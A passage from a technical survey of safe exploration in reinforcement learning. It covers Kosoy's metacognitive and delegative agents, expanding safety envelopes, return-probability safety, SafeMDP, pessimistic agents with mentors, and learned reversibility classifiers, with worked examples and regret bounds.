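- A control algorithm, which Kosoy calls "metacontrol", plans with that metahypothesis and acts in the world. The metahypothesis may leave some facts open. For example, it might list safe actions and several ways the environment could respond to them, none of which causes a long-term loss. The agent can then explore among the safe actions in the ordinary way.

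*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests basing the metalearning algorithm on methods that learn finite-state machines from two kinds of query. The learner can run the unknown machine on an input of its choice, or propose a machine and receive an input on which the proposal fails. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the machine's size. A metacognitive agent can make the first kind of query by running a program. It can't make the second directly, but it could test a proposal on random samples. If a coarse model predicts a value of 0.95 and the resulting policy earns only 0.8 in simulations of the prior, the model contains an error. Kosoy has to assume that the agent can then find a specific counterexample.

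All of these simulations are based on the agent's own beliefs, so a metacognitive agent with a mistaken prior will learn to plan well for that prior. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, for example, wrongly gives a high probability to hell after any change of habit.

### The opportunistic guarantee

In the simplest version, the agent finishes metalearning before it acts. Kosoy considers it more realistic for both algorithms to run together, with the agent looking for a metahypothesis that fits its current posterior. She calls the resulting guarantee "opportunistic". If the posterior ever admits a useful metahypothesis, the agent can exploit it from then on.

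Suppose the first ten switches in a corridor obey no simple pattern, but a sign after them shows how to set the rest. The guarantee allows the agent to do badly on the first ten, but the agent should do well after reading the sign. This guarantee is more realistic than requiring vanishing regret, which no agent can achieve on an unlearnable prior. But like other standards that judge an agent from its current situation, it does not cover a trap the agent enters before any useful metahypothesis is available.

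The agent also has to be able to experiment with programs more freely than with the world. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* treats it as a reasonable approximation that running most programs has no irreversible harmful side effects. An agent that survives long enough can then learn most facts about computations, even if the outside world is full of traps. This is plausible for the queries that matter here, since calculating the probability of falling off a cliff doesn't make the fall more likely. But it can't be true of every program, and Kosoy warns that an agent that dogmatically believes computation is harmless might simulate a malign agent that then escapes. Computation also takes time, and some options disappear before the agent has finished evaluating them.

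### Logical induction and the state of the proofs

Learning about computations resembles logical induction, Scott Garrabrant's method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Kosoy sees several gaps between that method and what she needs. Logical induction guarantees good beliefs but not success at goals, and it gives no useful rate of convergence. It learns from a fixed sequence of theorems, while a metacognitive agent should choose which programs to run. In its present form, it also does not account for computing resources or use what it learns to improve its own learning.

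Most of the metacognitive proposal is still a sketch. The query-learning theorems are about finite-state machines in general and don't address planning with traps. Kosoy writes that an efficient metalearning algorithm "probably" exists when the metahypotheses are small machines that satisfy appropriate assumptions, and she has not stated the opportunistic guarantee as a theorem.

Later work has proved related results. Kosoy has analysed regret for infra-Bayesian linear bandits and co-authored a paper on robust online decision making, but in both settings a bad choice in one round does not ruin later rounds. *Meta-learning emotional control in bandit tasks*, by Godara, formalises the choice of a reasoning algorithm in an unknown environment and studies it for two-armed bandits, which cannot contain traps either. None of this work establishes whether the sketch succeeds. Kosoy has not given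 up the wider programme, and a later review comment on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes several parallel lines of active research and more open problems than researchers.

### How good can a fast approximation be?

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also proposes to ask what share of the possible gain a fast algorithm can guarantee. Let π₀ be some baseline policy, π* the Bayes-optimal policy and E[U | π] the expected value of policy π under the prior. The approximation ratio of π is

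(E[U | π] − E[U | π₀]) / (E[U | π*] − E[U | π₀])

Suppose the baseline is to enter the left door immediately, which is worth 0.5. At γ = 0.99, the ratio is then 0 for posterior sampling, (0.792 − 0.5)/(0.938 − 0.5) ≈ 0.67 for one-step lookahead, and about 0.99 for the agent with an exact belief and a rounded future.

Kosoy hopes for results like those for other NP-hard problems, where researchers have conjectured the best ratio that any fast algorithm can guarantee. The corridor of switches shows that such a result would need restrictions. Suppose each clause has three different variables and all the clauses can be true together, so that the best value is close to 1. As the baseline, take settings that make at least 7/8 of the clauses true, which a fast program can always find. An algorithm that guaranteed even a tenth of the remaining gain would make at least 7/8 + 1/80 of them true, which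 Håstad's result shows to be NP-hard. So unless NP-hard problems have fast algorithms, no fast algorithm can guarantee a positive ratio for every prior and every baseline. Useful ratios might still exist for narrower classes of prior, or for baselines that leave easy improvements.

The outlook is similar for planning with hidden states in general. *how hard is rl* (2018) reports that even approximate planning cannot be done in polynomial time unless NP-hard problems can, and that the best practical solvers are fast but offer little or no guarantee of quality.

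Kosoy also asks whether finding the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-easy, meaning that fast algorithms for NP problems would solve it. If the problem is PSPACE-hard instead, she considers good approximation results much less likely. The answer seems to depend on the hypotheses. Observations can split a list of ten deterministic hypotheses at most nine times, so a complete policy has at most ten branches, and a program can check its value quickly. When transitions are random, a policy may branch at every step, and the PSPACE-completeness of hidden-model MDPs suggests that planning is then PSPACE-hard.

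## Exploring only what is known to be safe

Planning over every belief an agent might come to hold is hard, and when the environment contains traps, even checking whether a prior is learnable is NP-hard. A simpler strategy that avoids much of this work is to start with a few actions known to be safe, learn from them which other actions are safe, and repeat. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) describes a novice learning to fly a remote-controlled helicopter in this way. The pilot first lifts it barely off the ground and puts it down again. She then tries the other controls, always staying low enough that the helicopter would land safely if she switched it off.

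### The expanding safety envelope

Kosoy calls her version of this strategy the expanding safety envelope, or XSE. Each hypothesis comes with a set F of labelled actions, one or more for every state. The labels must meet two conditions:

- If the hypothesis is true, every labelled action is safe, so it keeps the best attainable long-run value.
- In every state, at least one labelled action is Blackwell-optimal under that hypothesis.

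F may contain all the safe actions, but it doesn't have to. The agent knows that an action is safe if the action has a label under every hypothesis that the agent still considers possible. It then proceeds in rounds:

1. In each state, the agent chooses at random among the actions it knows to be safe. If it reaches a state with no such action, the procedure fails.
2. Eventually the agent settles into a set of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting.
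3. It learns the transition probabilities within that set and discards the hypotheses that disagree with them.
4. With fewer hypotheses left, more actions may have a label under all of them. If so, the agent starts a new round with the larger set of actions.

The procedure succeeds if the agent finds enough safe actions to follow an optimal policy.

### Five states and two hypotheses

Suppose an agent starts at a gate with two doors and a bell. One door leads to a garden, which gives a reward of 1 per step, and the other to a pit, which gives 0. The agent can never leave the garden or the pit. Ringing the bell takes it to a green lamp or a red lamp, and from there it returns to the gate. The gate and both lamps give 0.3 per step. Under hypothesis L the left door leads to the garden, and under hypothesis R the right door does.

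| Action at the gate | Result under L | Result under R | Known to be safe at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | gate | gate | yes |
| Ring the bell | green lamp | red lamp | yes |
| Open the left door | garden | pit | no |
| Open the right door | pit | garden | no |

Let F contain all the safe actions, and suppose L is true. In the first round, the agent waits and rings at random, so it settles into moving between the gate and the green lamp, which rules out R. In the second round, the envelope also includes the left door, and the agent soon goes through it to the garden. The envelope now includes the optimal policy, as the second condition on the labels guarantees whenever a single hypothesis remains.

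Now suppose the bell is faulty and leads to the green lamp under both hypotheses. Ringing it can't rule out either hypothesis, so the envelope stops growing after the first round. The agent is safe but earns 0.3 per step forever. Unlike XSE, a Bayes-optimal agent would compare staying with opening a door at random, which is worth about 0.5 on average at a long horizon. It would therefore take the risk, but it would stay if the gate gave 0.6 per step instead of 0.3.

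The result also depends on which uncertainty comes from the agent's lack of knowledge and which from randomness in the world, a point Kosoy has made about traps in general. If a fair coin decided where a door leads at the moment the agent opened it, there would be only one hypothesis, and the best attainable long-run value at the gate would be 0.5. Opening either door would preserve that value, so both doors would count as safe, even though the agent's chances would be the same as with the faulty bell.

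The choice of labels matters too. If the designer leaves the working bell out of F, the envelope stalls even though the agent could easily learn which door to take. Too many labels can also do harm. Suppose a passage leads from the gate into a hall with the same two doors but no bell and no way back. Entering the hall is safe under both L and R, because the agent could then take the left door under L or the right door under R. But if the agent enters before ringing the bell, it can no longer find out which door is good. The designer can avoid this by labelling the bell and leaving out the passage, which the second condition allows.

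### Checking the envelope in advance

A program can check in polynomial time whether the envelope will grow far enough. For each hypothesis, it finds the sets of states the agent could settle into. These sets cannot overlap, so an environment with 50 states has at most 50 of them. In later rounds, different paths could lead to overlapping sets, which would multiply the cases. Kosoy therefore treats a whole set as explored once the agent can reach any state in it. She argues that this creates no new outcomes and removes only outcomes better than those that remain, so it cannot hide a failure.

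With 100 hypotheses and 50 states, the program stores at most 5,000 sets per round. The envelope grows only when the agent eliminates a hypothesis, so there are at most 100 rounds. This is far less work than exact planning can require, but the check rejects some priors that a more capable agent could learn, such as the one with the unlabelled bell.

Kosoy leaves several questions open, including what regret bound holds for priors that pass the check. If the bell leads to the correct lamp only 80% of the time, an agent that rings it forever will learn the truth, but a real agent has to stop at some point and may be wrong.

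For a prior that fails the check, Kosoy asks whether a program can find the most probable set of hypotheses that would pass. In the example with the faulty bell, if L has a probability of 99%, the agent could drop R and open the left door, with a 1% risk of the pit. With many hypotheses, choosing which to drop may be hard. Kosoy speculates that the answer depends on the unique games conjecture, an unproved claim that certain constraint problems are hard to solve even approximately. It might then be that no fast program can find the best set, but one can find a set whose probability is within some known ratio of the best. She would also like the agent to keep avoiding further traps if a hypothesis it dropped turns out to be true.

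Another hope is to apply the method to quasi-traps, which are mistakes that lose a lot of reward but that an agent can eventually reverse. If the agent could learn to avoid the worst quasi-traps without first falling into them, those quasi-traps would no longer determine the whole regret bound.

### Requiring a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel define safety by the agent's probability of returning to a home state. The agent has a belief over possible MDPs, and at each step it must start returning with probability 1−γ. An exploration policy is δ-safe if some return policy would then bring the agent home with probability at least δ, averaged over its belief.

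The return policy must be the same for all the MDPs. Otherwise the agent might know that it can get home without knowing how, as in the hall without a bell. The agent also cannot use the average of its models to judge whether it can return. If a door home is either always locked or always open, with equal probability, the agent has a 50% chance of getting back. But in the averaged model each attempt succeeds half the time, so an agent that keeps trying is certain to return.

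Moldovan and Abbeel argue against defining safety by sets of states or actions, which is what Kosoy's labels do. Suppose an action destroys the agent with probability 0.01. An agent that takes it once has a 99% chance of getting home, and one that takes it 100 times has a 37% chance, so the same action can be part of a safe policy or an unsafe one. Kosoy's definition avoids this problem because any chance of permanent ruin, even 1%, makes an action a trap if another action preserves the full long-run value. Moldovan and Abbeel consider this standard too strict to be practical for most machines, which always have some small chance of breaking.

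Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general. The method therefore uses a stricter condition that can be checked efficiently. This condition uses the average transition probabilities but subtracts a penalty wherever the agent is uncertain about them. As a result, the method never overestimates the chance of return but can underestimate it considerably. In one small example, it treated a 20% risk of getting stuck as 40%.

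They tested the method in a simulation of a rover exploring an area of Mars measuring 2 km by 1 km. The rover could drive down steep slopes but not back up. After 15,000 steps, the results were as follows, with information measured by the fall in the uncertainty (entropy) of the rover's map:

| Required chance of return | Information gained | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
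| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| none | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The rover without a safety requirement learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater, so moderate caution made exploration more productive in this simulation. But no policy met the requirement when it was set to a probability of 1, and lowering it from 0.98 to 0.70 more than quadrupled the information gained.

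### Certifying states before visiting them

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) makes stronger assumptions and obtains a guarantee for the whole run. The transitions are deterministic, and the agent knows them in advance. Each state also has a safety value, which the agent does not know and which must stay above a threshold h wherever it goes. The agent can measure this value, with noise, only in the states it visits.

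The agent can judge other states because the safety value is smooth, changing by at most L per unit of distance. A Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over smooth functions, gives the agent an estimate for every state with a margin of error. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, adds a state to its set only if the state passes three tests:

- It is safe. The lower estimate at some state already in the set, minus L times the distance, is at least h. With L = 0.1 per metre and h = 0, a lower estimate of 0.35 certifies every state within 3.5 metres.
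- It is reachable from the set in one step.
- It is returnable, meaning that a path through safe states leads back to the set.

Among the states that might enlarge the set, the agent then goes to the one whose value it is least certain about and takes a measurement there.

With probability at least 1−δ, the agent never visits a state below the safety threshold. After a finite number of measurements, it also finds every state that any safe method could certify as safe at a chosen precision ε. The bound on this number grows at least in proportion to 1/ε², so halving ε at least quadruples the bound.

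SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area of a simulated 120-by-70-metre part of Mars in 525 rounds. A version without the return test soon got stuck, and one without the safety test drove over the edge of a crater and attempted a slope that was too steep. Turchetta and colleagues used narrower margins of error than their theorem requires, so the theorem does not cover this experiment. With these settings, as in Moldovan and Abbeel's work, the safety requirement applies to each round separately, so small risks can add up over the whole run.

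Neither approach would let the agent at the gate enter the garden, because it could not come back. Requiring a way back makes sense when an agent cannot judge what lies beyond a one-way door, but it rules out good irreversible moves along with bad ones. Kosoy's labels allow irreversible moves once the agent knows enough about their value. SafeMDP could not handle the doors anyway, because it needs known transitions and a safety value that varies smoothly between nearby states, and the two doors might be a metre apart but differ sharply in safety.

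Later researchers have extended this approach beyond finite maps. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) cites Turchetta and colleagues alongside work on continuous actions, non-linear systems and safety functions that change over time.

### Planning for the worst plausible hypothesis

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent with a prior over a countable class of environments, which may be as large as the class of all computable ones. At each step, the agent ranks the environments by their current probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds β. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case among them. This approach does not use safety labels, assume a finite MDP or require the agent to return.

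With the working bell and equal probabilities for L and R, a pessimistic agent with β = 0.95 keeps both hypotheses. Opening a door without ringing has a worst-case value close to 0, while ringing first and then following the lamp has a value of nearly 1 under either hypothesis at a long horizon, so the agent rings. With the faulty bell, it waits at the gate and collects a reward of 0.3 per step. If L has a probability of 99%, the agent ignores R and opens the left door. At β = 0.995, it would keep both hypotheses and wait forever, even though opening the left door has an expected value of about 0.99.

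A pessimistic agent would seldom try anything new on its own, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor who can choose an action for it. The agent asks for help when its own worst-case value is zero. It may also ask when the mentor would do clearly better according to a hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor, both drawn at random from the agent's beliefs. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's own policy eventually becomes at least as valuable as the mentor's, while the probability of asking goes to zero.

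The main safety theorem concerns unprecedented events. Take any event E, such as a laboratory explosion, that a program can recognise within certain limits on time and memory. If β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never cause E unless the mentor has already caused it. The designers don't have to describe E or even think of it.

The proof uses a hypothesis that agrees with the true environment until E happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. Leike and Hutter used a similar hypothesis to show how a bad prior can paralyse an agent, but here it keeps the agent safe. Until E happens, no observation can tell it apart from the truth. As long as the agent keeps it among its plausible hypotheses, causing E has a worst-case value of zero. The probability that the agent causes E anyway is at most

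(1−β) / w

where w is the prior probability of this hypothesis. If w is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% requires β to be at least 0.99999999. Letting the mentor act alone for a while can help. If this raises the hypothesis to one in a thousand before the agent takes over, β = 0.99999 is enough.

The theorem requires the agent's class to contain the true environment and the corresponding zero-reward hypothesis for each event, and actual rewards to stay above some positive minimum. The theorem applies equally to good events, so an agent that has never opened the garden door may leave it shut until the mentor opens it. But the agent does more than imitate the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between two actions that give rewards of 1 and 1/2. In the long run, the agent takes the better action more than half the time, whatever the value of β.

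Cohen and Hutter do not give a practical algorithm for large classes of hypotheses, and their performance results do not bound how long the agent takes to match the mentor. They also cite 2003 experiments by Chris Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

### Cheap and expensive uncertainty

Optimism leads agents into traps, and pessimism can stop them from learning anything. Kosoy suggests that an agent should be optimistic about uncertainty when resolving it would sacrifice little value, and pessimistic when resolving it would sacrifice a lot. At the gate, ringing the working bell delays the garden by two steps, which reduces the normalised value by about 0.0014 at γ = 0.999. An agent that opens a door to find out could lose almost all of the value. Under Kosoy's rule, the agent should therefore try the bell and leave the doors alone until it knows more.

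A patient agent, with its long horizon, loses a much smaller share of its value to a quasi-trap than an impatient agent does, so it can be optimistic about more things without risking a large loss.

Kosoy claims only that the rule may be a good enough approximation of Bayes-optimal behavior. It is hardest to apply when the agent is unsure how much reward an experiment will lose. Suppose the bell has a 1% chance of dropping the agent into the pit. Testing the bell could then land the agent in the pit, so a strict pessimist would not ring it and would stay at 0.3 per step. A Bayes-optimal agent would ring it, because ringing and then following the lamp is worth about 0.99.

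### Estimating reversibility from experience

In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) train agents to recognise irreversible actions without a model of the environment. A neural network learns to predict which of two observations came first. If observations of a whole vase always come before observations of a broken one, breaking the vase is probably irreversible. One version of the agent receives a penalty for transitions that look hard to reverse. Another rejects such actions and samples again until it finds one that seems reversible enough.

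The second version kept a pole balanced on a cart seemingly indefinitely, even though the underlying policy chose its moves at random. In a grid world where an agent spoils grass by stepping on it, the filter prevented all such damage while the agent learned a task. However, the filter had learned from the records of an agent that moved at random, and collecting such records in the real world would require someone to make the damaging mistakes first.

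Grinsztajn and colleagues score an action by how often the state it leads to comes before the original state in recorded runs. They prove that this score is at least half the probability that the agent returns to the original state under its current policy. A very low score therefore shows that the agent seldom returns, but the agent may also seldom return when the score is high. Suppose a robot starts on the floor and has a 1% chance of climbing onto a shelf. If it succeeds, it jumps down and gets one more attempt, again with a 1% chance. In runs where the robot reaches the shelf, it is on the floor about as often before as after. Jumping down therefore scores about 1/2, as an easily reversible move might, although the robot gets back onto the shelf only 1% of the time.

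A low score can also be misleading, because the current policy may fail to find a way back that exists. In one Sokoban position, undoing a push takes at least 17 moves. If the policy takes every action with a probability of at least 0.05, the theory rules out a return within 17 moves only when the score is below about 4 × 10⁻²³, and no practical amount of data could establish that a score is that low.

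*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) uses human labels instead. Its method, PAINT, trains a classifier to recognise irreversible states, from which the agent cannot get back to where it started. When the classifier predicts that the agent is stuck, the agent asks a person to reset the environment and label its recent states. Every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so a binary search can find where the agent got stuck, using about ten labels for a run of 1,000 states. In a maze, PAINT used 3,260 labels for 200,000 states, and on two object-handling tasks it needed 80 and 124 resets.

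Their theorem bounds the total discounted reward lost because of an imperfect classifier. With rewards between 0 and 1, the loss is at most slightly more than 2δ/(1−γ)², where δ is the classifier's largest error on any state. At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 gives a bound of 200, although the agent can never lose more than 100. The largest error may also be in a state the agent has never visited, where nobody can check it.

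Xie and colleagues expect their agent to enter some irreversible states while it learns. This is acceptable when the mistake takes only a person's time to fix, such as putting a dropped object back on the table, but not when nobody can reset the state. SafeMDP's guarantees also rest on assumptions that may be false, but it certifies states as safe before the agent enters them. A classifier that learns from past accidents doesn't protect the agent in this way from a new kind of accident.

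### Where the first safe set comes from

Turchetta and colleagues call safe exploration hopeless unless the agent starts in a safe state. Their algorithm needs only one such state, provided the agent can stay there and somebody knows it is safe. In a 2018 discussion, Kosoy asked how such knowledge could arise. Evolution is a kind of learning algorithm that tries mutations without foresight, yet in billions of years no mutation has destroyed all life. She found this hard to explain unless destruction on that scale is hard to cause. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because nobody would be here to observe the outcome if evolution had ended all life.

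Kosoy proposed a "favourability" assumption about the environment. It involves a series of learning algorithms A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on, each more powerful than the one before, such as evolution, humanity and an individual person. A₀ falls into traps at a small rate ε₀ per step and runs for T₀ steps, with ε₀T₀ much smaller than 1. A₁ starts with everything A₀ has observed, which keeps A₁'s rate of falling into traps small, and the same holds for every later stage. If A₀ has a one-in-a-million risk per step and runs for 10,000 steps, its total risk is about 1%. Ten stages with this total risk would have a combined risk of almost 10%, and an endless series would almost certainly end in a trap, so the risk per stage has to fall if the series is to continue indefinitely.

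Kosoy's main critic replied that most species have gone extinct, that foreseeable technology could kill most or all humans, and that people cannot learn to avoid nuclear war by trial and error. Kosoy answered that this was her point, since people already know from earlier stages that nuclear war is a bad idea and don't need to test it. The critic then imagined an agent that gives a 5% probability to the hypothesis that nuclear war is beneficial. If it used posterior sampling, it would start a war in 5% of its learning periods. Kosoy thought that a suitable agent would presumably discard this hypothesis without testing it, but she only outlined how to make that precise.

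The critic also cited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, as a danger that no individual could have learned to handle alone. Kosoy replied that each generation builds on the knowledge of earlier ones. She added that, as far as she knew, governments acted on CFCs only after some damage was apparent, which would be too late for a risk that people must handle correctly the first time.

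Kosoy herself identified a more serious difficulty. Assuming that people will know enough to avoid each trap by the time they reach it may just be assuming that the prior is learnable, without explaining why. Her critic suggested some physical reasons. The effects of most actions stay local and fade, and small things can often model large ones, as a city can model a nation. Kosoy found these principles reasonable and noted that several of them make the world effectively reversible as long as nobody disturbs it too much. A more powerful agent can disturb it more, so this condition may not hold.

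*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that evolution selected humans for tasks such as gathering berries and running from lions, yet they can also write software and design rockets. This suggests that knowledge from a familiar environment can carry over to a very different one. The example doesn't show that the knowledge carries over safely, because rocket designers usually survive a failed rocket and can build another. A new agent does not have to go through the same trial and error if people who already know some of the traps can tell it about them.

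## Delegating doubtful actions to an adviser

A designer can write knowledge of traps into the agent's program, as when labelling actions for the expanding safety envelope, but human knowledge is often partly intuitive and hard to formalise. Kosoy therefore lets the agent delegate individual decisions to an adviser who has this knowledge, a setting that J. Clouse called "ask for help" in 1997. In Kosoy's version, delegative reinforcement learning, the agent learns in one continuous run without resets, and its regret goes to zero as the horizon grows, even if the environment contains traps.

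### What the adviser must be like

At each step, the agent either takes an ordinary action or delegates. If it delegates, the adviser chooses an action, which has the same effect as if the agent had taken it. The agent then sees the adviser's choice and the new state.

Kosoy calls an adviser ε-sane if he meets two conditions in every state:

- He takes only safe actions, so he never lowers the best attainable long-run value.
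- He takes some Blackwell-optimal action, one that is best at every sufficiently long horizon, with probability greater than ε.

The agent knows the states, the actions and the rewards. It starts with N equally probable hypotheses. Each hypothesis combines a table of transition probabilities with a description of how the adviser would behave if that table were correct, and this adviser must be ε-sane for that table.

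These conditions closely resemble the ones for labels in the expanding safety envelope. The actions that the adviser might take under a hypothesis serve as that hypothesis's labels. The two methods differ when the agent runs out of safe experiments. At the gate with the faulty bell, the envelope stops growing and the agent stays there forever, whereas an agent with an adviser can delegate, and the adviser will eventually open the right door.

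### The algorithm

Kosoy's algorithm is posterior sampling with a check before each action. It has two settings, an interval length of m steps and a probability threshold η:

1. At the start of each interval, the agent draws one hypothesis at random from its current belief and keeps it for m steps.
2. At each step, it looks up an optimal action for the current state under the drawn hypothesis, choosing one that the adviser would take with probability greater than ε.
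3. It takes this action itself if the adviser might take it under every hypothesis still on the list. If he would never take it under even one of them, the agent delegates.
4. It updates its belief by Bayes' rule, using the new state and, if it delegated, the adviser's choice.
5. It drops every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below η.

If the agent drops the hypothesis it drew, then for the rest of the interval it takes any action that passes the check in step 3, and delegates when no action passes. The agent runs this check using only its hypotheses about the adviser, without consulting him.

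Dropping hypotheses lets the agent take calculated risks. Suppose it faces the two doors, each look is right 80% of the time, and the adviser usually looks but sometimes opens the good door. If looks favouring the left door outnumber those favouring the right by three, the other hypothesis has a probability of 1/65, or about 0.015. With η = 0.02, the agent drops that hypothesis and opens the left door without help, accepting a 1 in 65 chance of permanent loss. With η = 0.01, it would delegate again.

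### Two states and an idle adviser

An agent without help has an average regret of at least γ/2 in Kosoy's pair of two-state environments. A sane adviser in state 1 can take only the harmless action, which is *a* in environment 1 and *b* in environment 2.

Suppose environment 1 is the true one and the agent draws hypothesis 1. The agent intends to take a, but under hypothesis 2 the adviser would never take a, so the agent delegates. The adviser takes a, which reduces the probability of hypothesis 2 to zero, and the agent takes a by itself from then on. If the agent had drawn hypothesis 2 instead, it would have intended to take b, delegated for the same reason and learned the same thing. Either way, it delegates once and has no regret.

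This adviser is perfect, but the theorem requires much less. We can add a third action, c, which keeps the agent in state 1 but forfeits that step's reward. One idle step makes no difference in the long run, so c is safe. An adviser who takes c nine times out of ten, and otherwise takes whichever of a and b is harmless, is ε-sane for any ε below 0.1.

The agent delegates as before, but usually sees c. Since c is equally likely under both hypotheses, its belief stays at one half. Each delegation has a 10% chance of revealing the harmless action, so the agent delegates ten times on average. After that it never idles again:

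| γ | Agent's regret | Adviser's regret if he always acts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.474 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.083 | 0.9 |
| 0.999 | 0.009 | 0.9 |

The agent outperforms its adviser because it uses the adviser only to learn which actions are safe and which environment it is in, and works out the best policy itself. Plaut and colleagues identify this as a difference from their own method, in which the agent tries to match its mentor.

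Slot machines are an extreme case, since none of their arms is a trap. An adviser who pulls arms at random is then ε-sane for any ε below one divided by the number of arms. If the agent always delegated to him, its regret would not shrink unless every arm paid the same. Under Kosoy's algorithm, the agent never needs to delegate, because the adviser might pull any of the arms. The agent learns from the payouts as usual.

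The agent has to see the rewards to do this. In an earlier version of the problem, where only the adviser sees them, Kosoy had to assume that the best action was the one the adviser was most likely to choose.

### Why a few delegations are enough

In the idle-adviser example, the agent initially needs one more bit of information to know its environment. Each delegation has a 10% chance of supplying that bit, or a tenth of a bit on average, so the agent needs an average of ten delegations.

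Kosoy extends this reasoning to any finite list of hypotheses. The agent delegates an intended action only when the adviser takes it with probability greater than ε under the hypothesis the agent drew, but never takes it under some other surviving hypothesis. Both hypotheses have a probability of at least η, so watching him must be informative. If the agent has dropped the hypothesis it drew and no action passes the check, the adviser's choice will contradict at least one surviving hypothesis.

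The agent's initial uncertainty is ln N nats, so it can expect to delegate at most about ln N/(ηε) times, up to a constant factor. For two hypotheses with ε = 0.1 and η just below 1/2, the exact bound is about 36 delegations, while the agent needs ten with the idle adviser.

The calculation assumes that the agent never drops the true hypothesis. To justify this, Kosoy first analyses an imaginary agent that receives a signal identifying the true hypothesis whenever that hypothesis's probability falls below η. She then shows that the real agent drops the true hypothesis with probability at most η(N−1), and otherwise behaves exactly like the imaginary one.

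### The regret bound

Let A be the number of actions and κ the slope that Kosoy uses to measure how much a recoverable mistake can cost, averaged over the hypotheses. In the idle-adviser example it equals 1, because idling costs one step of reward. Kosoy's theorem bounds the Bayesian regret by

C [ ηN + κ/m + √( (1−γ) m ln N / η ) + (1−γ) m (ln N / η²)(1/ε + A) ]

where C is a constant that does not depend on the problem. Each term accounts for one way of losing reward:

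| Term | Source of the loss |
|---|---|
| ηN | Dropping the true hypothesis |
| κ/m | Ending an interval in a worse state than necessary |
| √( (1−γ) m ln N / η ) | Following a wrong hypothesis until the rewards expose it |
| (1−γ) m (ln N / η²)(1/ε + A) | Intervals in which the agent delegates |

The κ/m term depends on the adviser's safety. If the agent and the adviser take only safe actions, the limiting value V⁰ of the state they reach stays the same on average. At a discount factor of γ, a state's value differs from its limit by at most κ(1−γ), so each interval can lose only about κ(1−γ) of later value. About 1/((1−γ)m) intervals carry appreciable weight, so the total loss is at most about κ/m. Entering even one trap would lower V⁰ itself, and the argument would no longer hold.

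A smaller η makes it less likely that the agent drops the truth, but it also means more delegations and slower learning. Longer intervals reduce the κ/m term and increase the two terms after it. Kosoy balances these effects by letting η shrink in proportion to (1−γ)^(1/4) and m grow in proportion to (1−γ)^(−1/4). All four terms then shrink like (1−γ)^(1/4). As a corollary, for γ close enough to 1, the regret under every single hypothesis is less than

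C · Ξ · (1−γ)^(1/4), where Ξ = [ N⁶ ln N (1/ε + A)(κ + 1) ]^(1/4)

The number of delegations is of order (1−γ)^(−1/4), except with a probability that also goes to zero. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on the regret falls to a tenth and the total number of delegations grows about tenfold.

### How long the horizon has to be

For two hypotheses, two actions, ε = 0.1 and κ = 1, the factor Ξ is

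[ 64 × 0.693 × 12 × 2 ]^(1/4) ≈ 5.7

Kosoy doesn't give a value for C, so this example uses C = 1. Regret cannot exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when 5.7(1−γ)^(1/4) is below 1. This requires γ to be above 0.99906, which corresponds to a horizon of about 1,065 steps. Guaranteeing a regret of at most 0.1 requires a horizon of about 10.6 million steps, or four months at one step per second. If C were 10, both horizons would be 10,000 times longer.

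The number of hypotheses makes a much larger difference:

| Hypotheses N | Ξ | Horizon for regret 0.1 in every environment | Horizon for regret 0.1 on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.7 | 1.1 × 10⁷ | 6.7 × 10⁵ |
| 10 | 86 | 5.5 × 10¹¹ | 5.5 × 10⁷ |
| 100 | 3,200 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 1.1 × 10¹⁰ |

The last column is lower because the bound on the average is N times smaller than the bound for each environment, and the necessary horizon grows with the fourth power of the bound.

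In practice, an agent may do far better. With the idle adviser, its regret is 0.009 at a horizon of 1,000 steps, where the theorem guarantees nothing. The bound on delegations is just as loose. For two hypotheses and two actions at a horizon of 100 million steps, Kosoy's formulas give intervals of 70 steps and a threshold of about 0.014. With C = 1, they allow an 11% chance of more than 28,000 delegations, which is only 0.03% of the horizon.

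### Limits of the theorem

The list of hypotheses must be finite, and even a finite list can be too long for the corollary to be useful. If an agent is unsure about ten transition probabilities and considers ten possible values for each, it has ten billion hypotheses, and the corollary guarantees nothing until the horizon exceeds 10⁶² steps. Kosoy has also proved that a countably infinite list is learnable if every finite part of it is, but that result gives no rate.

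Plaut and colleagues write that Kosoy's regret bound grows linearly with the number of states, but her theorem contains no such factor. A larger environment does usually need more hypotheses, however. For trap-free environments, her later work *Dimensional regret without resets* derives a bound that depends on measures of how complex the class of environments is to learn, not on the numbers of states and actions. She intends to extend this result to delegation.

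Plaut and colleagues also object that the agent has to compute a Bayesian posterior, which is intractable without strong assumptions. This is easy with a short explicit list of hypotheses, since each step requires only one multiplication and one check per hypothesis, but with ten billion hypotheses the updates alone would be impractical. Using an adviser also saves computation, because the agent plans for one hypothesis at a time and avoids the NP-hard problem of finding a Bayes-optimal policy with traps.

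No single version of the agent has vanishing regret as the horizon grows, because η and m must be chosen for a particular γ. If the agent at the two doors keeps η at 0.02, it still runs a 1 in 65 risk of permanent loss when it opens a door, even at a horizon of a billion steps. The designer also needs to know every hypothesis's Blackwell threshold in advance.

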